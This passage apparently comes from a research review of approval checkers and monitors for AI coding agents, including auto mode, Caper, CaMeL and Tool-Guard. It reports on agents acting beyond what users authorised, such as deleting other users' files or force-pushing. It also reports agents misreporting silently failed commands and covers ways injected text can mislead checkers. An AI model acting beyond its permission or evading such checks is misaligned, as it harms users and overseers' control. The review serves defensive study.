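The studies measured different outcomes, so their percentages can't be ranked precisely. The pattern could arise because examples are easier to judge than commands, or because people look harder when they expect mistakes. The participants' tasks also differed. In the studies of code and queries, their whole task was to find the right answer, while the permission prompts interrupted people doing something else.

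Yan's results suggest that plain language alone isn't enough to stop people from approving overreach. The prompts named the data, recipient or amount involved, but people still approved 40% of overreaching actions even when they decided on each action separately. People may have wanted some of the actions they approved, though, which could not be true of the planted commands.

None of these studies directly compares showing users small examples at points of doubt with asking them to approve commands repeatedly. A direct test would give everyone the same agent session with the same mistakes. Some people would see each command as the agent wrote it, and others would see an example of its effect, such as the names of the branches it would delete. Records from everyday use can't replace this experiment. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, but plans may contain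 more to object to.

TiCoder and ARTEMIS can also decide what to ask, because they generate several versions and look for disagreements. An agent usually proposes a single command. To ask only when in doubt, it would have to generate alternatives too, or use another model to pick out the commands that need a person's attention.

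## Tests of automatic approval in coding agents

The best-documented approval checker is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and warns that it "does not guarantee safety".

### How auto mode decides

A tool call can take one of three routes, which Anthropic describes as follows:

1. Calls that only read, such as opening a file or searching code, run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as one that allows code formatters.
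2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Checking each one would slow down routine coding, and users can review the edits later through version control, which keeps a history of the files.
3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project folder.

Auto mode ignores broader rules that users have set, such as one that allows any Python script, because a script can do almost anything.

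The checker works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt answers "block" or "allow" in a single token. If it answers "allow", the call runs. If it answers "block", the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the call runs. Most calls never reach the slower second stage.

The instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or weakening security, and a few exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already lists. They also explain what counts as permission. Anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" is a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix. The checker must also judge a command by what it would do instead of how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then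 runs it, the checker has to evaluate the script.

Anthropic gives the checker only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations because they might mislead the checker, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. It also leaves out the results of earlier calls because attackers can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic included both, the checker did worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's permission. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

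Under this design, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up. It also can't determine who owns the job. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the checker's input. By August, these included whether the agent was about to send code to a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

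When the checker blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode returns control to the user.

### The companies' own error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 52 real *overeager* actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised.

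| | False alarms on real calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because the actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. There could be many of these, given how few planted commands the testers in Anthropic's later study blocked, and they may also be harder for a model to spot. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls used to measure the false-alarm rate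 include those that skip the checker. If they do, the rate among checked calls is higher than 0.4%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The checker treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

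Later in the year, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the checker more information about its surroundings, the checker missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

OpenAI has published similar figures for Auto-review, the approval checker in its coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, and Auto-review checks only the actions that need to leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 needed review and 7 were refused. In a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. Users approve almost everything, so this is only weak evidence that its approvals were right. Auto-review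 also caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that make it easy for an agent to do too much. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete code branches. Some name the target, as in "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a". Some only hint at it, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and others cover a range of tickets.

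Each request comes with a list of permitted targets, which depends on the ticket, the owner and the environment. An action is *out of scope* if it affects anything not on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a Claude Opus model labelled each one using the list. A person who independently labelled 50 of them agreed with the model on 44.

| | Out of scope, allowed | Out of scope, blocked | Permitted, allowed | Permitted, blocked | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
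|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions sent to the checker | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Unchecked file edits | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The agent made the unchecked edits because it often couldn't find the usual command for a task. To delete stored files, for example, it removed their entries from objects.json, the file that listed them. This file was in the project folder, so auto mode allowed the edits without a check. The agent made 49 of the 78 missed changes to stored files this way. Version control is less of a safeguard here because an edit to a file that controls a live system can do damage before anyone reviews it.

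Overall, auto mode made little difference on these tasks. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely without a checker and 32.8% with one.

### Why 17% became 81%

The unchecked edits account for about 11 points of the difference, since the miss rate is still 70.3% without them. The rest comes mostly from how actions were chosen and labelled in the two tests.

Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone. In AmPermBench, by contrast, the names of a permitted and a forbidden target may differ by one letter, such as job-dev-4812-a and job-dev-4812-s, and a command to cancel either looks routine. The checker seems to respond more to the breadth of a command than to whether its target is permitted. It missed 94% of out-of-scope actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request was broadest, though differences between the four kinds of task explain part of this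 gap.

The labels also follow different standards. Anthropic relied on an objection from a person who knew the situation, while AmPermBench applies fixed rules even where the request doesn't mention them. Its broadest requests ask about "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, and the slightly narrower ones say "my", but the list of permitted jobs is the same for both. So if the agent cancels a colleague's stale job after a request about "the stale jobs", the benchmark counts the checker's approval as a miss.

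Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly. Neither rate is the miss rate for everyday work, which would depend on how often users make such vague requests and how often agents then overstep without anyone noticing.

### Three products, with stronger models and more context

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the AmPermBench requests on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They counted only actions that reached a checker, so unchecked file edits don't affect their results. They labeled the actions with code instead of a model.

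| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Because each checker judged only its own agent's actions, comparing the rates within each row of the table is more useful than ranking the products. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two checkers blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. So on these requests, a block was almost no evidence that an action was out of scope.

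Yang and colleagues then sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from each company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, and the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. On 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, the same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

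Such failures can make a checker look safer than it is. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked the model Qwen3.5-9B to explain its verdicts in a structured format. In each run, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers were unusable, and every unusable answer blocked the action. Constrained decoding with a JSON schema made all the answers usable, and the model then approved up to 6 of the 80 forbidden actions.

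Adding a second checker can also do more harm than good. In another of their tests, with 1,215 access requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one. A second model caught that one but also rejected 171 permitted requests.

More context didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge 227 of the recorded actions using the same procedure. The average miss rate was 58% when the models saw the request and the tool calls, 62% when they also saw the results of earlier calls, and 59% when they were also told each target's current owner and status. The false-alarm rate, however, fell from 25% to 16%. With all the extra information, the miss rate fell from 80% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5 but rose from 36% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

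### What happened when the request stated the rules

The likely reason is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that were not stated in the request or any earlier tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker approved. The reference answer allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, so information about who owned each file would not be enough for the checker to catch the error.

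Yang and colleagues tested this by adding a statement of scope to each request. For the stored files, for example, a statement might permit deleting only those in the "dev" environment that belong to the user alex and the component "auth". It doesn't list the files themselves. The three checkers then judged the same recorded actions with and without these statements:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
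|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, whereas making a checker stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. The original rates differ from those in the previous table because they come from a new run of the checkers. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds, so any single figure is rough.

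Once the rules were explicit, the extra context became useful. In the common procedure, stating the rules cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results cut it further to 2%. The effect was larger for job cancellations. A cancellation command often contains only an identifier, so a checker that can't look up the job's owner can't apply a rule about ownership. With the rules alone, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had tool results. Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its checker therefore makes such commands harder to check, although showing them would give attackers a way to influence the checker.

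Some of the remaining misses occurred because Codex's checker approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but whose likely harm seemed limited. The checker rates how well the request authorises an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of those 16 approvals mentioned something like reversibility or small scale.

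Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the benchmark's own answers. Real users would have to think of the rules themselves and may not manage this in advance, since most participants in Yan's study of standing rules chose "ask".

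### Is it an error to approve an action that breaks an unstated rule?

There is a good case that the miss rates of 54% to 93% mainly measure missing information, and that the rates of 8% to 26% better measure the checkers' judgment. Deleting a colleague's stale files matches a request to delete "stale files", even if the user would object. A checker that sees only the request and the command has no basis for allowing one such deletion and blocking another.

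Jing and colleagues provide some support for this with a benchmark that keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund may be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after the employer withdraws it. Two of the eight checkers they tested classified all 160 cases correctly, so some models can judge permission well when given the evidence.

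The opposing argument is that the checkers should have blocked the actions because permission was uncertain. Anthropic's own rules treat a target that the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, so auto mode should stop an agent that guesses which job "cancel my job" refers to. Most people would also expect an assistant to ask before deleting a colleague's files.

But a checker that followed this standard consistently would also block many permitted actions, because the agent often picks the right targets from the same vague words. AmPermBench would count those blocks as false alarms. If a permitted and a forbidden action look the same to the checker, it will get one of them wrong whether it allows or blocks them. It is better to ask the user which targets they meant. Auto mode makes this less likely because, according to Anthropic's documentation, it encourages Claude to keep working instead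 of stopping for clarifying questions.

The high miss rates are still a reason to be careful about giving an agent vague instructions about shared systems. They support having agents ask about scope, or setting default rules about ownership, more than they support building a more capable checker. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often agents would need to interrupt users with such questions.

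### Running a command before approving it

A checker can also lack information about the command itself. The command `make clean` might delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on what the project's Makefile tells it to do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a checker called Caper that judges a command by its effects:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
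2. It runs the command and records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords or keys, and whether it tried to connect to the network.
3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a program called "tool", which also replaced a source file with a comment. Auto mode allowed the program to run. Caper detected the change, undid it and reported the problem, and the agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself.

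Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks of this kind, each with a harmless version that has the same request and command. They used the same agent model throughout. The checker in the rows below is GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result for auto mode doesn't show how it performs with Anthropic's own models.

| Checker | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.6% | – |
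| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, in place of auto mode's checker | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, in a simpler agent | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |

The last two rows show why the harmless twins matter. A model that couldn't observe the effects prevented much of the harm, but it did so by flagging commands indiscriminately. Predicting the effects reduced harm further but didn't reduce false alarms. The model could distinguish a dangerous command from its harmless twin only when it observed the effects.

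These tasks suit Caper because the harm is always hidden in the code the command runs. On SABER, a benchmark with a wider range of harms, replacing auto mode's checker with Caper lowered the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to cut off the network. A malicious program could also detect the test environment and delay its harmful actions. Caper's report would list the files a command deleted, but if the user had stated no rule about those files, the model would still have to determine whether the user wanted them deleted.

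### Compiling a written policy into checks

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which uses a language model to turn an organisation's written rules into checks before an agent starts work. When a customer-service agent tries to change a booking, code checks facts in earlier tool results, such as dates and amounts. A separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and can revise its action. But after two revisions, the next attempt runs without a check, so JevAct can't reliably stop an agent that persists.

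All eight agents tested did better with JevAct on simulated telephone-support tasks. The share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Agents fail these tasks mainly by giving up too early, and JevAct checks for that separately, so much of the gain may not come from preventing wrong actions. The airline tasks better test whether an agent's bookings and cancellations follow the policy. On those tasks, the same measure rose for four of six agents and fell for two.

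Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a policy that doesn't depend on the task. For each tool call, a model answers five fixed questions:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the request justify the details of the call?

Fixed rules then turn the answers into a verdict. Suppose Alice asks an agent to refund Bob and the agent tries to pay Eve. The model should answer "no" to the last question, and a rule then denies the payment. Reviewers can later see which answer caused the decision. Ma and colleagues found the verdicts 31% more consistent than those of a model that decided directly, though their tests mainly concern prompt injection.

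Fixed rules can't correct a wrong answer, and the last question is hard to answer when the request is vague. The question about clarity may be more useful then, because a rule could require the agent to ask the user whenever the model labels the goal ambiguous.

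## Records of approval and execution in everyday use

Records of everyday use come from people working on their own projects. They can show what people approve and what their computers then execute, although nobody has labelled the actions as right or wrong.

### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company had reported 93% in March. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude presents for approval.

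Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. 62% of users had tried the mode that turns off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

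People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

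### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If so, careful users would approve most prompts too. For example, if users should refuse 3% of commands, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 97%, and so would someone who read nothing and refused 3% at random.

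The testers in Anthropic's controlled study blocked 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If everyday users caught the same share and rejected nothing else, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all prompts were dangerous (0.03 / 0.136), which is implausible. Everyday users must catch a larger share than the testers did or reject many commands for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach.

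People can also approve most commands and still supervise closely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of their prompts, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Across all the agents, only 59% of agent-written code ended up in users' commits. A language model classified the objections, and developers who publish their sessions may be unusually attentive. Most of these corrections came after the agent had acted, which is soon enough to discard bad code but too late to prevent a command from deleting a shared branch.

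A survey provides more direct evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Overall, 64% gave one of these answers for at least one kind of action. This share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

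Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample isn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

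### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from account holders who had agreed to its use. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file could rate 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

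Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. In an invented example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious unrequested harm, and the systems flag all 24. If they flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although serious harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged or reviewed.

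Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause production-level harm, which makes manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode may also look worse than it is if its sessions run longer, because the agent then has more chances to do damage.

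The grading could favour auto mode too. The grader had to decide what the user had asked for, and auto mode's checker often gets this wrong. If both misread a request in the same way, the grader will treat some of the checker's misses as authorised. The grader could also count an action in a manual session as unrequested harm when the user hadn't requested it but had knowingly agreed to it.

As in the tester study, Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The figures are consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but they are weak evidence that it cuts harm by more than half. Assigning the starting mode at random would give a much better estimate.

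### Records from database assistants

Companies that run database assistants have published less, and they mostly count how often people accept the output. At Pinterest, users accepted the assistant's first attempt 20% of the time early on and over 40% later, according to ZenML's *Text-to-SQL System with RAG-Enhanced Table Selection* (2024). *SiriusDeliver* (2026) describes an agent at Tencent that prepares data-warehouse tasks. The agent completed and submitted 73.5% of them without engineers changing its work by hand.

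*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot at LinkedIn with over 300 weekly users. A third of chat sessions end with the user pasting the chatbot's code into the editor. 95% of users' ratings of its queries were at least a pass, but experts judged only 53% of its answers on an internal benchmark to be correct or nearly correct. The users and experts judged different questions, so this gap doesn't prove that users overlook errors.

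Acceptance is also weak evidence of accuracy when users can't see the errors. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) points out that a wrong number can reach a dashboard without any sign of a problem. Experts could find such errors by reviewing real queries. *RAG-Driven Data Quality Governance for Enterprise ERP Systems* (2025) reports that two database administrators reviewed six months of queries at one company. But the paper gives the number of queries as 2,847 in one place and 347 in another, so its error rates are hard to rely on.

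A correct query can still lead to a wrong answer when a model puts the result into words. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested this on Chicago crime data. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the model wrote 2,158,806. Of 849 answers that should have contained a single large number, only 399 (47%) repeated it exactly. The share rose from about a fifth in the earlier runs to 100% in the later ones, but the experiment could not show why.

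### How a tool call changes on its way to a program

A call can also change before it executes. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens in everyday use. A call has *intent-execution correspondence* if the executed action is the one the call specifies under the tool's description. "Intent" here means the call as the model wrote it, not what the user wanted.

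A shell command reaches a program through five *hops*:

1. The agent's software packages the call as data.
2. A wrapper passes the command to a shell, often with some text of its own.
3. The shell parses the command.
4. The operating system passes the resulting arguments to the program.
5. The program parses its arguments.

Because running the recorded commands again could do damage, the researchers launched each one in the usual way but replaced the program that would execute it with a *witness*, which only reports what it receives. Bash, for example, can load a chosen file before it runs a command, so they used one to report the command's text. For PowerShell, they used a parser to read each script without running it, and a dummy program to record the arguments a real program would have received.

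The receiver's own parser then determined whether the meaning had changed, because different text can mean the same thing. In Bash, for example, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word. In a hand-labelled sample, comparing only the text wrongly flagged a change in 15 of 35 pairs whose meaning was the same.

The main records cover 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows for six developers at one company. Yang and colleagues focused on the 11,982 *exposed* calls, which contained something that a hop from one program to the next might alter, such as embedded code, pairs of backslashes or very long text.

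| Calls | Exposed | Changed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code's Bash tool | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| PowerShell, both agents | 4,491 | 297 | 6.6% |
| All | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

About 2.5% of all recorded calls therefore changed. The true figure is probably higher, because the replay used the shortest wrapper and longer wrappers cut off more commands.

The path to Bash cut off very long commands, which caused an error, and merged pairs of backslashes into single ones. Of the 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran before the researchers installed a fix, 535 (80.7%) took the wrong action with no reported error.

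The errors that did appear were often misleading. Of 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parse error, 306 were valid as the model wrote them, but the agent saw an error that seemed to be about its own text. It recovered from 162 of these failures by retrying, gave up on another 30, and never retried the remaining 114.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. For two outside developers on Windows, only 7 of 657 exposed calls changed. On Linux, none of about 167,000 commands changed when the agent's software passed them to the shell as a single argument. Some products that typed or rewrote commands did alter them.

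### A command that loses a backslash

Suppose that a user asks an agent to remove every line that mentions the folder `data\backup` from a list (an invented example). The agent writes a command for the text editor sed:

`sed -i '/data\\backup/d' list.txt`

Backslashes have a special meaning in sed's search patterns, so the pattern needs two to match one in the file. The command is correct, and a good checker would pass it. If the path merges the two backslashes, Bash receives this instead:

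`sed -i '/data\backup/d' list.txt`

Now sed reads `\b` as a word edge, so it searches for "data", then a word edge, then "ackup". No line can match, because there is no word edge between two letters. The program deletes nothing and reports no error, so the agent may tell the user that the lines were deleted.

An extra shell can also turn text into a command. Bash runs anything between backticks unless the quoting prevents it, so an agent that tries to write the word `date` in backticks to a file may write today's date instead. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran models' commands directly and then through one additional shell. The extra shell lowered the success rate by 55 to 73 percentage points. Among the failed runs, 23% to 47% still returned the exit code for success. Sending the commands over a real remote connection had almost the same effect, so this problem isn't limited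 to Windows.

A check on the text a model emits therefore doesn't cover the executed action unless the path from output to execution preserves that text. This limit applies to schemas, judges, approval checkers and users who read the command. A checker such as Caper, which observes a command's effects, can avoid the problem if its trial run uses the same path as the real run.

### Delivering the call unchanged or refusing it

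Li and colleagues tested telling the model about the extra shell so that it could adjust its quoting. This recovered 30 to 61 points for six of eight models but didn't help the other two. Yang and colleagues built INTACT, which repairs the command's path instead. Extra quotes or backslashes often just move the damage to the next parser, so INTACT sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse.

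For Claude Code's Bash tool, INTACT saves the command in a file and passes only a short instruction to load that file, so backslashes reach Bash unchanged. If no channel can carry the command, INTACT refuses it and reports to the agent what didn't run. For example, the Windows shell cmd.exe stops reading at the first line break, so INTACT refuses multi-line commands there.

To test the repair, the researchers replayed the agents' recorded actions from 173 failed benchmark runs that contained a changed call, with the faulty hops repaired. Of these runs, 137 (79.2%) now succeeded. None of 187 failed runs without a changed call succeeded when replayed, so the repair wasn't just making the tasks easier. On one path with two faulty hops, repairing only the earlier hop recovered 31 of 69 failures, repairing only the later one recovered none, and repairing both recovered all 69.

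INTACT also handled 3,577 commands in the developers' everyday sessions, including all 227 that would have changed without it, and typically added 4 milliseconds per command. An approval checker given only the instruction to load a file could not determine what the file would do, so Yang and colleagues make sure that Claude Code's permission rules still apply to the agent's original command.

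## Tests under attack

Most of the error rates so far are for unintended mistakes. An attacker looks for mistakes that a check will miss, so a low miss rate on ordinary errors doesn't show that the check is hard to defeat. How hard it is to defeat depends more on which of its inputs the attacker can write.

### What an attacker may control

An attacker who can't change the user's request may still control other text:

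- data that the generating model reads, such as an email, a web page or a file
- data that the checker reads
- tool descriptions, which tell a model what each tool does and how to call it
- the contents of a database

The table shows which of these could make each check pass an action the user didn't request. Its entries follow from how the checks work.

| Check | Data the generating model reads | Data the checker reads | Tool descriptions | Database contents |
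|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence with a trusted reference answer | No | No | No | Only if they supply the constraints |
| Agreement between one model's translations | Yes | No | Yes | If the model reads them |
| Constrained decoding | Yes, among permitted outputs | No | Yes | If the model reads them |
| Direct judge or back-translation | Through text copied into the action | Yes | If the judge reads them | If the judge reads them |
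| Tests or contracts extracted from the request | If the extracting model reads it too | Yes | If the extracting model reads them | If the extracting model reads them |
| Approval checker | Through text copied into the tool call | Yes | If the checker reads them | If the checker reads them |
| User confirmation | Through what the agent shows the user | Yes | Through what the agent shows the user | Through what the agent shows the user |

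A solver is the hardest part to mislead because it doesn't follow instructions written in English. But if the model reads the same hostile text each time it translates a request, ten translations can all specify the same wrong action, and agreement between them won't reveal the error without a trusted reference answer. Hostile text may also lead a model to write tests that are too weak, which models sometimes do even without an attacker.

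Because a judge is also a language model, text that misleads the agent may mislead the judge too. Wang and colleagues call this a circular dependency. Keeping outside text away from the judge reduces the risk, as Claude Code does by hiding tool results from its approval checker. A more ambitious defence labels each piece of data by how much the system should trust it. Wang and colleagues found no such labels in the 21 production systems they examined.

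### Planning before reading outside data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is the starting point for many of these defences. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short Python program, before the system reads any outside data.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as variables and doesn't show them to the planning model.
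3. When the plan needs something from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and emails him "Meeting at 3pm". Hostile text in a chat message can't add another step, because the plan is already complete. But the text can still make the second model return the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the tags. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the email.

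*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves *noninterference* for designs of this kind, which means that changing data labelled as untrusted can't change any value that tests as trusted. This guarantee doesn't cover the plan, so if the planning model misreads the request, the system will carry out the wrong plan even without an attacker.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent included text from a database in its instructions to another, which then treated the whole message as trusted. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but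 only modestly fewer for the strongest models.

Because the plan exists before anything runs, software can also check it as a whole. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues describe a rule that a security team must approve any step that cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, searches the possible paths through the plan for one that breaks the rule, and returns that path to the planning model so it can repair the plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it assumes that a loop could run any number of times.

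CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, which is risky when outside companies supply the tools. A hostile description can influence an agent even if the agent never calls the tool it describes. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five other defences against such descriptions and found that attacks still succeeded relatively often.

Their own defence, Tool-Guard, checks whether each proposed call fits the request and whether its arguments come from the request or earlier results. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and has the model plan the next step twice, once using only the descriptions of the listed tools and once using only the remaining descriptions. A hostile description among the remaining tools can then no longer influence how the model uses the listed ones. Tool-Guard cut attack success to a negligible level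 and used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an agent with no defence.

### Paying the bill in a file

Suppose a user writes "pay the bill in this file". The account number and the amount have to come from the file, which someone else wrote. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a policy that would forbid this:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a *tainted* value is one that depends on untrusted data. The policy blocks payments to an attacker's account, but it also blocks the payment the user asked for.

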